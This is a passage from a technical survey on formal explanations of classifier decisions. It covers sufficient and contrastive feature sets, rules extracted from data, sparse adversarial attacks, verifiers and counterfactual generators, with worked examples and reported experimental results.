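Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a set of features able to flip the decision at one radius can still flip it at any larger radius. However, a set that is minimal at one radius may not be minimal at a larger one. In the table, {1,2,3} is a CXp at 0.5 but not at 0.75, where its subsets {1,3} and {2,3} can also flip the decision. The network is also a counterexample to Huang and Marques-Silva's statement that the number of AXps never decreases as the radius grows, since it has three AXps at 0.6 and two at 0.8.

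The measure of distance matters as well as the radius. If $\epsilon$ limits the sum of the changes instead of each change separately, the score can fall by at most $\epsilon$, so the empty set is sufficient for any $\epsilon$ below 1.5. At exactly 1.5, the input (1, 0.5, 0) is allowed, and it flips the decision with feature 1 unchanged. The sets {1} and {} therefore stop being sufficient at the same radius, so {1} is never an AXp under this measure. If $\epsilon$ limits the number of changed features, a limit of one makes the empty set sufficient again, because no single change flips this decision.

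Removing the limit can make explanations useless when features can take any real value. In an example from Huang and Marques-Silva, an input is in class 1 if $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$. For the instance (1,1,1), feature 1 is sufficient if the changes add up to at most 1. With no limit, raising $x_2$ to 4, raising $x_3$ to 4, or lowering $x_1$ to 0 flips the decision on its own, so the only sufficient set is all three features.

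### Bounded changes to words

La Malfa and colleagues restrict the changes because, they argue, if a left-out word could become any point in the embedding space, the only sufficient set would in most cases be the whole text. Even a small radius can have this effect. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest sufficient set contained all ten words at a radius of 0.1. In one comparison, the average explanation grew from 5 words at a radius of 0.01 to 5.5 at 0.05 and 7.5 at 0.1, though lengths varied widely. The running time of the faster of their two algorithms rose from about 8 seconds to over 2,500.

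It is hard to say what a distance of 0.1 between two word embeddings means. For most of their experiments, La Malfa and colleagues therefore used a box built from actual words, which was easier to interpret and tune and also sped up verification. For a word $w$, let $NN_k(w)$ be the $k$ words whose embeddings are closest to that of $w$. In each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest to the largest value among those embeddings:

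$$\mathcal{B}(w) = \prod_{j=1}^{d}\Big[\min_{u \in NN_k(w)} \mathcal{E}(u)_j,\ \max_{u \in NN_k(w)} \mathcal{E}(u)_j\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{E}(u)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the embedding of $u$, and $d$ is the number of coordinates.

The box contains all $k$ neighbors, so a certificate covers every combination of left-out words replaced by their neighbors. But the box also contains points that are not words. If embeddings had two coordinates and the nearest words lay at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), the box would include (1,1), where there may be no word. A verifier could refute an explanation with that point even if no actual replacement flipped the decision. To show a user a sentence that disproves the explanation, the tester would still have to find a combination of real words that flips the decision.

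The choice of embedding also affects which replacements are tested. La Malfa and colleagues trained theirs on the sentiment task itself, which tends to place words that indicate the same class close together, so the nearest neighbors of "dreadful" are likely to be other negative words. With a small $k$, the test mostly checks whether the decision survives replacements with similar sentiment, which is a much weaker requirement than surviving any replacement.

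The number of neighbors, $k$, can affect whether a decision counts as biased. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if permitted changes to only the protected words, such as people's names, can flip it. They found biased decisions for a review of an Austin Powers film with $k = 27$ and for a review of *Frida* with $k = 375$. A box with more neighbors contains every box with fewer, so raising $k$ can turn an unbiased decision into a biased one but never the reverse.

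### Are the flipping inputs realistic?

Bounding the changes can still leave inputs that make no sense. Census data, for example, may record relationship and marital status as separate features, so a search over every combination of their values will include unmarried husbands. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) object in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that such inputs make sufficient sets unnecessarily long and contrastive explanations suspect. There seems little reason to reject an explanation if the only input that flips the decision could never occur.

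They solve this by writing background knowledge as a set of constraints $\varphi$ and allowing only the inputs that satisfy them. They extract the constraints from the training data. For each feature, their program searches for short if-then rules that predict it without exception in that data, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married".

Suppose the three-feature network has its original 0-or-1 features, and its data support the rule "if $x_2 = 0$, then $x_3 = 1$". This rule excludes (0,0,0) and (1,0,0), leaving (0,1,0) as the only contrastive example. Its changed set is {1,3}, so {1} is now sufficient, although (1,0,0) was a counterexample before.

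Yu and colleagues prove that the hitting-set duality still holds as long as the instance satisfies the rules. They also prove that every AXp found without the rules contains an AXp that is valid with them, and that every contrastive explanation (CXp) found with the rules contains one that is valid without them. On a census income dataset, adding the rules shrank the smallest sufficient sets by about half and enlarged the smallest sets able to flip the decision.

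| Classifier (census income data) | Smallest AXp, without and with rules | Smallest CXp, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 7.46 → 3.65 | 1.00 → 1.60 |
| Boosted trees | 5.02 → 2.84 | 1.10 → 2.13 |
| Binarized neural network | 7.51 → 3.00 | 1.40 → 2.15 |

(The sizes are averages. The gain is not always this large: for boosted trees on a lending dataset, the smallest AXps only went from 1.99 to 1.80 features.)

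All of this assumes that the rules are true of every input that matters, and not merely of the training data. One of the paper's own examples shows how much depends on that. A decision list predicts an income of at least $50,000 for anyone who is married. Otherwise it predicts less than $50,000 for men whose relationship is not "husband", and at least $50,000 for everyone else. It predicts less than $50,000 for a separated man whose relationship is "not in family", and the AXp is {status, relationship, sex}. Yu and colleagues then add the rule that every man who is "not in family" is separated, which makes {relationship, sex} sufficient. (They add that the contrastive explanation {status} grows to {status, relationship}. This needs the further rule that husbands are married, since otherwise changing the relationship to "husband" would flip the decision by itself.)

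The rule about men who are "not in family" fits the paper's six-row table because the only such man in the table is separated. But the rule also excludes a married man who lives apart from his family, and he is the input that would refute {relationship, sex}.

With more data the rules are better, but they still have exceptions. Yu and colleagues extracted an average of 2,116 rules per dataset and tested them on held-out data, where a rule failed on about 0.92% of rows on average. If those averages apply to a typical dataset, a held-out row breaks about 19 rules on average. The violations may be concentrated in a small share of the rows, but those rows are real data that would be wrongly ruled out as impossible.

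Exceptions cause a second problem when the instance being explained is one of them. If the explanation fixes all the features mentioned in a rule that the instance breaks, no permitted inputs remain, because every input with the same values for those features also breaks the rule. The explanation then passes the test without any inputs being checked. A tester should therefore confirm that the instance satisfies every rule before relying on any of them.

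As safeguards, Yu and colleagues propose discarding rules that are not accurate enough on held-out data and reporting which rules an explanation depends on. Their procedure first checks whether the explanation is sufficient without any rules. If it is not, the procedure removes each rule in turn and keeps only those whose removal would make the explanation insufficient. A person can then read the remaining rules and decide whether to believe them. In the census example, this would expose the rule about men who are "not in family".

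Even correct rules about the features can make an explanation depend on how the features are related, not only on how the classifier uses them. Yu and colleagues describe a classifier with three yes-or-no features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, that returns class 1 when at least two of them are 1. The instance is (1,1,0), and the background knowledge is that whenever $c = 0$, both $a$ and $b$ are 1. Under this rule {c} is sufficient, so "because $c$ is 0" is a valid explanation for class 1. But in the classifier itself, $c = 0$ counts against class 1. The explanation is valid only because $c = 0$ implies that the other two features are 1, and a user who took it as a description of the classifier would get the role of $c$ backwards.

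Whether unrealistic inputs should count depends on the purpose of the test. A bank explaining a past decision to a customer has little reason to mention inputs such as an unmarried husband. But if the bank wants to know whether applicants could change the decision by entering false or inconsistent information, it should test the full range of inputs.

### Stored samples only

The most restrictive option is to permit only inputs already on file. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) presents fast algorithms for such sample-based explanations. The permitted set $P$ is a table of inputs with their classes. Each row in a class other than $c$ is a contrastive example, and comparing it with the instance gives one changed set to hit. With $n$ rows and $m$ features, this takes at most $mn$ comparisons. The method requires no verifier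 or access to the classifier's internals, so it can be used when the owner keeps them secret.

Their running example has four yes-or-no features and the instance (1,1,1,1), which is in class 1. The first sample has seven rows, four of them in class 0.

| Row in class 0 | Changed set |
|---|---|
| (0,0,0,0) | {1,2,3,4} |
| (0,0,1,0) | {1,2,4} |
| (0,0,1,1) | {1,2} |
| (0,1,1,0) | {1,4} |

Feature 1 appears in every changed set, so {1} passes. The explanation {2,4} also passes. Adding the nine remaining inputs completes the table of sixteen. Three of the new rows, (1,0,0,1), (1,0,1,0) and (1,0,1,1), are in class 0 even though feature 1 still equals 1, so {1} is not sufficient. The explanation {2,4} still passes, and {1,2} becomes the other AXp.

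Marques-Silva and colleagues call sample-based sufficient sets "optimistic" because a new contrastive example may still refute them, as it may whenever the collection of contrastive examples is incomplete. A single query at (1,0,1,1) would have refuted {1}, but a method that uses only the seven stored rows will never make that query.

In larger feature spaces, stored rows, like LIME's random samples, cover only a tiny share of the relevant inputs. Real rows may be more relevant than random ones, but they leave out rare combinations of feature values for the same reason that rules extracted from them do.

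In *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2026), Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva present CovAXp, an algorithm that looks for short explanations of this kind. They tested it on random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees, using 35 datasets and at most 10,000 stored rows for each. Its explanations averaged 2.48 features, close to the optimum of 2.36. They are probably this short partly because the samples contain few of the inputs that could refute them. The same kind of sample still refuted many explanations from Anchors, which failed to exclude at least one stored row of another class in 256 instances.

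Two stored rows rarely have exactly the same value for a real-valued feature. If no other applicant has an income of exactly $51,237, then income differs in every other row, so {income} hits every changed set and passes the test for any classifier. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues therefore let the user define when two values count as similar, either by sorting values into ranges or by setting a tolerance $\alpha$ so that $a$ and $b$ are similar when $|a - b| < \alpha$. They used ranges in their experiments.

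The tolerance used to decide whether a feature has changed also affects the verdict. If it is small, nearly every feature counts as changed and almost any explanation passes. With a large tolerance, a row from another class may be similar to the instance on every feature. Its changed set is then empty, and no explanation can hit it, not even the full set of features.

The classes in a sample may be the classifier's outputs or the labels that came with the data. Marques-Silva and colleagues explained existing datasets in their experiments, although they note that they could have sampled a classifier instead. An explanation computed from dataset labels identifies the features that determine the label in those records. If the classifier's outputs differ from some of the labels, the explanation may be wrong about the classifier even on those records.

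## Generating contrastive examples

A table of stored inputs contains only the flipping inputs that someone recorded. A tester who can run the classifier can look for others. The most useful ones change few features, because small changed sets are harder to hit. Suppose an explanation consists of 100 of an image's 784 pixels, picked at random. It has an 87% chance of missing a changed set of one pixel, a 25% chance of missing a set of ten, and less than a 0.1% chance of missing a set of fifty. Real explanations are not random, but they too hit large sets more easily than small ones. If changing one feature alone can flip the decision, every sufficient set must contain that feature.

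The least compute-intensive way to find contrastive examples is to guess which changes might alter the classifier's decision and run the classifier on the changed inputs. Verifier queries take more compute, but they also find examples that guessing misses.

### Sparse adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that flips the classifier's decision. A sparse attack changes only a few features. La Malfa and colleagues use one on their text classifiers. Their routine takes a candidate explanation and works as follows:

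1. Set $k$, the number of words to change, and a limit on the number of rounds.
2. Generate a batch of altered texts. For each one, pick $k$ words outside the explanation and shift their embeddings by the fast gradient sign method. This method computes the slope of the classifier's error with respect to each number in the embedding, then moves that number in whichever direction increases the error. The result must stay within the permitted changes.
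3. Keep the altered texts that get a different class. If there are none, start another round with the same $k$ and new random choices.
4. Otherwise, save the text that harms the prediction most, lower $k$ by one and start another round.
5. Stop when $k$ reaches 0 or the rounds run out, and return the last text saved.

For the three-feature network at (1,1,1), suppose the candidate explanation is the empty set and the step is large enough to move a feature from 1 to 0. Every slope of the score is positive there, so the attack lowers whichever features it picks. With $k = 3$ it finds (0,0,0). With $k = 2$ it succeeds if it picks features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 3, but not features 1 and 2. With $k = 1$ it fails in every round, so it returns the example found with $k = 2$, either (0,1,0) or (1,0,0). Both change as few features as possible.

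The slopes can also mislead. Let the instance be (0,0,0), which is in class 0. Setting feature 3 to 1 flips the decision, and so does setting features 1 and 2 to 1 together. But the hidden unit outputs 0 both at (0,0,0) and after a small change, so the slopes for features 1 and 2 are both zero. An attack that follows the slopes will find the changed set {3} but never {1,2}. The explanation {3} then seems to pass, although (1,1,0) refutes it.

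Attacks on images have the same weakness. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks that may change a fixed number of pixels to any color. One of them, sPGD, follows the gradient and accepts every step. Another, Sparse-RS, picks pixels and colors at random and keeps a change only if it brings the image closer to another class. On two networks trained to resist sparse attacks, sPGD failed on 75–84% of images and Sparse-RS on 35–61%. On an ImageNet network with a limit of 50 pixels, sPGD did better, failing on 30.5% of images compared with 40.3% for Sparse-RS. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but turning a black pixel white is a large change, so how well the gradient predicts the result depends on the network.

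The paper's attack, GRS, uses the gradient to propose pixels and colors but keeps a change only if it moves the classifier's actual output closer to a different decision. Researchers currently measure this kind of robustness with an ensemble that runs sPGD twice and Sparse-RS once. GRS came within one percentage point of the ensemble or beat it in 17 of 18 settings, using less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation. A tester can adapt such an attack by forbidding it to change the pixels in the explanation. The sets of changed pixels may still be larger than necessary, because the attack searches for any flip within a fixed number of pixels, not the smallest change that causes one.

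### Checking every single feature, then every pair

Bassan and Katz use a verifier to find all the smallest contrastive examples, starting with single features. For each feature, they fix all the others at the instance's values and have the verifier search for a value of that feature that changes the class. They then test pairs the same way, leaving out features that can change the class alone, since any pair containing one of those adds nothing new.

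For the three-feature network, the three single-feature queries find no contrastive explanations (CXps). Of the three pairs, changing {1,3} or {2,3} can flip the decision, but changing {1,2} cannot. The six queries therefore find both CXps.

An image with 784 pixels needs 784 single-feature queries and up to $784 \times 783 / 2 = 306{,}936$ queries for pairs. If 100 pixels can each flip the decision alone, 233,586 pairs remain to test. Testing triples could take up to 80,007,984 more queries.

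Each query is fairly easy because the verifier has only one or two features to vary, but finishing 306,936 queries in the hour that Bassan and Katz allowed per image would require 85 per second. Their networks were small, with hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons. In their MNIST experiments, the program found many single-pixel contrastive examples early on, then slowed down when it reached pairs. They note that images close to the decision boundary, like the ones they chose, tend to have larger explanations, so other images may behave differently.

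If pixels can take only 256 shades of gray, the single-feature search does not need a verifier, because a tester can run the classifier on all $784 \times 255 = 199{,}920$ single-pixel changes. Checking every change to a pair of pixels would take about 20 billion runs.

Single features that flip a decision can help show what a classifier has learned. In their 2020 work on "why" and "why not" questions, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real image of a six, changing any one of several pixels near the edge could flip the decision. The program that generated the fakes had often left gray pixels along the edges, and the classifier had apparently learned to associate them with fakes.

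### Shrinking a large changed set

An attack may return an example with many unnecessary changes. The simplest remedy is to restore the features one at a time, keeping each restoration if the decision remains flipped and undoing it otherwise. Starting from (0,0,0) as a contrastive example for (1,1,1):

| Feature restored | Input | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0,0) | 0 | keep the restoration |
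| 2 | (1,1,0) | 1 | undo it |
| 3 | (1,0,1) | 1 | undo it |

The final input is (1,0,0), and its changed set is {2,3}. If the search had begun with feature 2, it would have ended at (0,1,0), with changed set {1,3}. Running the search in several orders takes little computation and can produce different small sets from the same large one.

This version only requires running the classifier, but it can get stuck. Suppose the features can take any value from 0 to 1 and the search starts from (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), which scores −0.1 and is in class 0. Restoring feature 1 or feature 2 raises the score to 0.3, and restoring feature 3 raises it to 0.5. Each restoration returns the input to class 1, so the search stops with all three features changed. The remaining features would have to move further, from 0.4 to 0, to offset a restoration.

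A verifier solves this by letting the remaining features take any permitted values. With feature 1 restored, it can return (1,0,0). Ignatiev and colleagues use this version in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. One pass through the features is enough, because a feature that must stay free when many others are free must also stay free when fewer are. On neural networks with 7 to 60 inputs, the method took an average of 28 queries and 0.06 seconds per example. The resulting sets contained about two features on average, with a median of one.

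Testing one feature at a time takes too many queries for a large image if only two pixels matter. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, instead use binary search, which they call dichotomic search. They order the features and find the shortest initial segment that can flip the decision when its features are free to vary. The last feature in that segment is essential, since the segment cannot flip the decision without it. They discard the features after it, leave the essential feature free, and repeat the search on the shorter list until the essential features can flip the decision by themselves.

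For the three-feature network, freeing feature 1 does not flip the decision, nor does freeing features 1 and 2, but freeing all three does, so feature 3 is essential. Next, freeing feature 3 alone does not flip the decision, but freeing features 1 and 3 does, so feature 1 is also essential and the result is {1,3}.

Finding a CXp of $k$ features out of $m$ takes a number of queries proportional to $k \log m$. A binary search over 784 pixels takes about ten queries, so finding a CXp of two pixels takes at most about 30, including a final search to confirm that nothing is missing. For a CXp of more than about 78 pixels, restoring the pixels one by one takes fewer queries.

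Izza and Marques-Silva tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), allowing each pixel to change only slightly. They also ran a parallel version, SwiftCXp, which tries up to 30 cutting points in the list at once. When few features remain, SwiftCXp can test several of them at once and add them all if none can be restored. They set a time limit of four hours per image.

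| Network | Largest change per pixel | Average pixels in CXp | Binary search, one query at a time | SwiftCXp, 30 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gtsrb-dense | 0.15 | 216 | none finished | 68 s |
| gtsrb-convSmall | 0.008 | 130 | none finished | 18 s |
| mnist-dense | 0.08 | 186 | 611 s, 1,235 queries, 20% unfinished | 588 s |
| mnist-denseSmall | 0.08 | 67 | 75 s, 386 queries, 35% unfinished | 91 s |
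| mnist-conv | 0.15 | 572 | none finished | 933 s |

The sets are large because each pixel can change so little that many have to change together. Large sets remove the advantage of binary search. On mnist-dense, binary search took 1,235 queries, whereas restoring pixels one at a time would have taken at most 784. Starting from the verifier's first flipping input, which changed 59% of the pixels on average, would have reduced the one-at-a-time count to about 460.

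Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that SwiftCXp significantly outperforms the sequential search. SwiftCXp finished on every image, which is a big improvement. But on the two networks where the sequential search often finished, the average times were similar, even though SwiftCXp had 30 processors.

Sets this large are also of limited use for testing, because an example that changes 572 pixels refutes only explanations that fit entirely within the other 212.

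### Listing one contrastive explanation after another

After finding one CXp, a tester usually wants a different one that does not contain the first. Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) do this by adding a condition to the next search. If the search has found {2,3}, the condition is that feature 2 or feature 3 must keep its original value. This blocks {2,3} and every set that contains it.

A related algorithm, MARCO, comes from work on contradictory constraints, and Izza and Marques-Silva adapt it to classifiers. It lists abductive explanations (AXps) along with the CXps. At each step, a logic solver divides the features into fixed and free ones in any way that the conditions so far allow. If the free features can flip the decision, the program shrinks them to a CXp and requires future divisions to fix at least one of its features. If they cannot, the fixed features are sufficient. The program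 then shrinks the fixed set to an AXp and requires future divisions to free at least one of its features. On the three-feature network, a run might go like this:

| Fixed | Free | Can the decision flip? | Found | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3 | yes | CXp {2,3} | fix 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | yes | CXp {1,3} | fix 1 or 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | no | AXp {3} | free 3 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | no | AXp {1,2} | free 1 or 2 |

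No further division is possible, so the list is complete. Feature 3 must be free, and the first two conditions then require fixing both features 1 and 2, which would violate the last condition. The same approach works with any test of whether the free features can flip the decision. Canizales and colleagues use a variant for their image concepts that needs only one model run per check, as long as their monotonicity assumption holds.

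Listing every explanation is sometimes practical. Ignatiev and colleagues did so for every instance in six datasets, using boosted trees with 50 trees per class. On a lending dataset, instances had an average of 2.0 CXps and 1.8 AXps, which took about 16 solver calls to find. On German credit data, the averages were 66.8 CXps and 59.2 AXps, and finding them took an average of 748 calls and 17 seconds, with a maximum of 7,829 calls for one instance. The CXps were small, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features across the datasets.

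For other classifiers, the list of CXps can be exponentially long even when there are few AXps. Suppose a classifier has twenty features in ten pairs, and its decision stays the same as long as at least one pair is unchanged. There are ten AXps, one for each pair. But flipping the decision requires changing one of the two features in every pair, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ CXps. With 392 pairs of pixels, there would be $2^{392}$ CXps.

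When it isn't feasible to list every CXp, the order of the search matters. Ignatiev and colleagues also ran a search that returned the smallest CXps first. For a classifier that distinguishes threes from fives, they collected the first 2,000 CXps for each image, and for an image of a five these ranged from one to six pixels. Searching in this order finds the most useful examples early, and any CXp not yet found must be at least as large as the last one found.

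One way to get a smallest CXp directly is to search for a flipping input that changes at most $t$ features and find the lowest possible $t$ by binary search. This takes few queries, but each is harder because the verifier has to choose which features to change. Izza and Marques-Silva describe another method, which gives an optimization solver the goal of keeping as many original values as possible while changing the class. (Their formula requires the class to stay the same, which must be a misprint, since the best answer would then be the instance itself.)

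### Counterfactual generators

Many programs already generate flipping inputs, but their purpose is to show people how they could get another decision. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might learn that a higher income and a smaller loan would have led to approval. Among the well-known generators, Growing Spheres samples inputs at increasing distances from the instance until one flips the decision, then undoes changes that aren't needed for the flip. A method by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell searches for an input that is close to the instance and gets the desired class. DiCE can run in several ways, one of which samples inputs randomly and then reduces the number of changes.

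Ignatiev and colleagues compared them with formal search on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, which had 27 features on average. The classifiers were boosted trees and small neural networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. The last row of the table gives the results for finding one contrastive explanation (CXp) with a solver.

| Method | Flips found, trees | Mean features changed | Mean time | Flips found, networks | Mean features changed | Mean time |
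|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 3,754 | 2.31 | 0.48 s | 3,755 | 2.08 | 0.41 s |
| Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.51 | 5.52 s | 3,692 | 9.84 | 27.55 s |
| Wachter | 3,461 | 20.59 | 41.13 s | 3,357 | 20.12 | 4.16 s |
| Formal search | 3,755 | 1.97 | 0.78 s | 3,755 | 2.06 | 0.06 s |

On models this small, a tester has little reason to prefer Growing Spheres or Wachter's method to a formal search. DiCE is nearly as fast as the formal search, and its sets of changed features are close in size and sometimes smaller. On neural networks trained to recognize promoters (DNA sequences that start the copying of a gene), DiCE changed an average of 4.2 features and the formal search 6.1. The formal search guarantees a minimal set, meaning that no feature can be removed from it, but a different set may be smaller. On networks too large for a verifier, generators such as DiCE may be the only option besides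 adversarial attacks.

Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading the table as a general ranking. Wachter's method minimizes the total size of the changes rather than their number, so it tends to make small changes to many features, and its examples would benefit greatly from shrinking. On trees, Ignatiev and colleagues found an AXp of the new decision that left out at least one changed feature for 99% of Wachter's examples and 23% of DiCE's. For Wachter's examples, the AXp left out half of the changed features on average. Restoring the omitted features cannot undo the flip, because the AXp guarantees the new class whatever values they take.

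### Changes that can flip a decision and changes that guarantee a flip

A CXp does not specify which new values will flip the decision, or whether the decision will stay flipped if other features change too. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore define a stronger kind of explanation, a conjunctive counterfactual explanation (CFXp). It consists of features to change, with their new values, and a "support", a set of features that must keep their old values. The decision is then guaranteed to differ from the original, whatever values the other features take.

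For the input (1,0,0), which is in class 0, one CFXp is to change feature 2 to 1 while keeping feature 1 at 1, which guarantees class 1 whatever the value of feature 3. Another is to change feature 3 to 1, which works without keeping any other feature fixed. For the input (1,1,1), setting features 2 and 3 to 0 guarantees class 0 whatever the value of feature 1.

To find a CFXp, the program first finds a CXp and a flipping input $y$ that changes exactly the features in the CXp. It then computes an AXp for $y$ that includes the changed features, and the other features in this AXp are the support. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that such an AXp always exists.

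The guarantee was much stronger for trees than for neural networks. On average, 58% of the features could take any value with trees, but only 17% could with networks. For 22% of the networks' predictions, no feature was free to vary, so the guarantee covered only the original input.

This guarantee is valuable to someone receiving advice on how to get a loan, but it adds nothing to a test of sufficiency. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that minimal CFXps change exactly the same sets of features as CXps. The other inputs covered by a CFXp also change all of these features and possibly more, so any explanation that they refute has already failed. A tester can therefore skip the second step, which took most of the running time. Finding every flipping input that changes the fewest possible features is even less useful. Ignatiev and colleagues tried this for trees and found up to 17,697 such inputs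 for one prediction, and 428 of the 3,755 searches timed out after five minutes.

### Faults to check for

Before using an example to refute an explanation, a tester should check that the example is permitted and that it flips the decision. An attack may push a pixel's brightness above its maximum, and a generator may propose a negative age. Ignatiev and colleagues ran the classifier again on every example and rejected values outside each feature's range. But a range check can miss impossible values between valid ones. The researchers treated every column of their data as numerical, so a neural network's solver could set a yes-or-no feature to 0.5. An input with that value cannot refute an explanation if only 0 and 1 are permitted.

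Rounding can change the class of an input near the decision boundary. In the three-feature network with values between 0 and 1, the exact score of (1, 0.1, 0.4) is 0, which means class 0. But ordinary computer arithmetic, working from left to right, gives about $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$, which means class 1. Subtracting 1 from $x_1$ before adding $x_2$ gives exactly 0 again. Whether this input is a contrastive example therefore depends on the order in which a machine does the arithmetic.

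This is a practical problem for verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware. The organizers scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. With the tolerance, though, one tool could prove a property and another could "refute" it with an input that counted as a violation only because of the tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that counterexamples were therefore checked without any tolerance. The organizers fixed the software version and the platform so that others could reproduce the results, but acknowledged that borderline cases still have no answer independent of the implementation.

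Contrastive examples often lie close to the decision boundary because a solver stops at the first input that changes the class and meets its conditions. Ignatiev and colleagues required the new class to win by a margin of at least $10^{-4}$, and 35% of their examples for neural networks had almost exactly that margin. An extra optimization step moved the examples further from the boundary and took an average of 4 milliseconds. A tester should also run each example on the software that will make the real decisions, since that is the classifier the explanation is about.

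Ties need an explicit rule. The three-feature network assigns a score of 0 to class 0, so a tie counts as a flip from class 1. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts an attack as successful only if another class scores strictly higher. Requiring a margin avoids ties but can miss real flips. If every feature of the network can fall by at most $\epsilon$ from (1,1,1), the first flip occurs at $\epsilon = 0.5$, where the score reaches 0. A search that requires a score of $-10^{-4}$ or less finds no flip until $\epsilon = 0.5001$.

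Finally, a large pool of examples may contain little variety. Izza and Marques-Silva listed 100 CXps for one traffic-sign image. The sets averaged 59 pixels but drew on only 160 different pixels in total, so each of those pixels appeared in 37 sets on average. An explanation that includes a few of the most common pixels could hit nearly all the sets and still be far from sufficient. Blocking each set after finding it does not prevent this, because the next set can differ by a single pixel. To get a substantially different example, the tester can fix the most common pixels and search for a change to the others that flips the decision, similar to a search that alternates attacks with hitting sets.

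## Checking a given explanation

With a collection of contrastive examples, a tester can check an explanation in four steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. Turn the explainer's output into a set of features $S$.
2. Compare $S$ with the changed set of every stored example. If $S$ misses one, the explanation has failed.
3. If $S$ hits them all, hold the features in $S$ at the instance's values and run an attack on the others.
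4. If the attack finds nothing, run a verifier on the same region, which contains every permitted input that agrees with $v$ on $S$.

The test ends as soon as any step produces an input that matches the explanation but changes the classifier's decision. Verifiers search for the same kind of input, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) certifies the explanation, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) notes.

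| Outcome | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | a permitted input that agrees with $v$ on $S$ and gets another class | $S$ is not sufficient, and neither is any subset of it |
| Certified | a proof that the region contains no such input | $S$ is sufficient for these permitted changes, and so is every set that contains it |
| Undecided | the attack failed and the verifier stopped without an answer | nothing about whether $S$ is sufficient |

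### Turning scores and rules into sets

LIME and SHAP score every feature but don't specify how many features make up the explanation. The usual solution is to rank the features and take the top $k$, but the tester must still decide whether to rank by absolute weight or to include only features that support the decision. In LIME's flu example, the absence of fatigue counts against the diagnosis, so it could appear in the first kind of list but not the second. The tester should choose a rule in advance, because trying several and reporting the best result would make the explainer look better than it is.

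A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, a property that *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) calls monotonicity. Each ranking therefore has a smallest $k$ for which its top $k$ features are sufficient, and every longer list is also sufficient. A tester can find this $k$ by binary search. With 784 pixels there are 785 possible values, counting zero, so the search takes at most ten queries.

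In the three-feature network, suppose an explainer ranks the features 1, 3, 2. The set {1} fails because of (1,0,0), and {1,3} passes, so $k = 2$. With the ranking 3, 1, 2, the set {3} passes, so $k = 1$.

Stored examples can shorten the search. Let $r(i)$ be the position of feature $i$ in the ranking. The top $k$ features hit the changed set of an example $x$ exactly when $k$ is at least the position of the best-ranked changed feature. The smallest sufficient $k$ is therefore

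$$k^* = \max_{x:\ \kappa(x) \neq c}\ \min_{i \in \Delta(x)} r(i)$$

For the ranking 1, 3, 2, the best-ranked feature in {1,3} is in position 1 and the best-ranked feature in {2,3} is in position 2, so $k^* = 2$. If the tester has only some of the examples, the formula gives a lower bound on $k^*$. The tester can then run the verifier at that value of $k$. If the verifier certifies the set, the search ends after one query, because the stored examples already rule out every shorter list.

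The smallest sufficient $k$ does not always give a minimal explanation. For the ranking 1, 3, 2, the shortest sufficient list is {1,3}, which is not minimal. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) warn in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that binary search over an arbitrary order may not produce a minimal set, as in this example. They also argue that the set may switch from insufficient to sufficient at several points in the order, which would make the search unreliable. Monotonicity rules out repeated switches when every candidate consists of the top features of a single list.

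SHAP ranks feature 3 first for this network, so the smallest sufficient $k$ is 1. The linear classifier $t$ has identical SHAP values, but its smallest sufficient $k$ is 2, so the scores alone cannot determine $k$. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* gives examples where the only relevant feature has a SHAP score of 0. Ranking by absolute score puts that feature behind every irrelevant feature with a nonzero score, so the top-$k$ set is insufficient until it includes all of those features and the relevant one.

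Rules from Anchors need a different conversion. The rule "a credit score of 649 or less means a bad loan" covers a range of scores. For an applicant with a score of 640, the set {credit score} covers only inputs with a score of exactly 640. If the rule has no exceptions, the set is sufficient, but it can be sufficient even if the rule fails at a score of 600. Testing the rule itself requires letting the credit score take any value up to 649 while all the other features also vary.

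### Certifying an explanation with bounds

A verifier can check many inputs at once. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, takes a range of values for each feature and calculates a range for every unit in the network. Here are the ranges for the three-feature network with {3} fixed and with {1} fixed.

| Quantity | {3} fixed | {1} fixed |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | [0, 1] | 1 |
| $x_2$ | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
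| $x_3$ | 1 | [0, 1] |
| $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Score $s$ | [0.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] |

With {3} fixed, the score is always at least 0.5, so the class is always 1 and {3} is certified. The calculation covers all real values between 0 and 1, which include the original 0-or-1 inputs.

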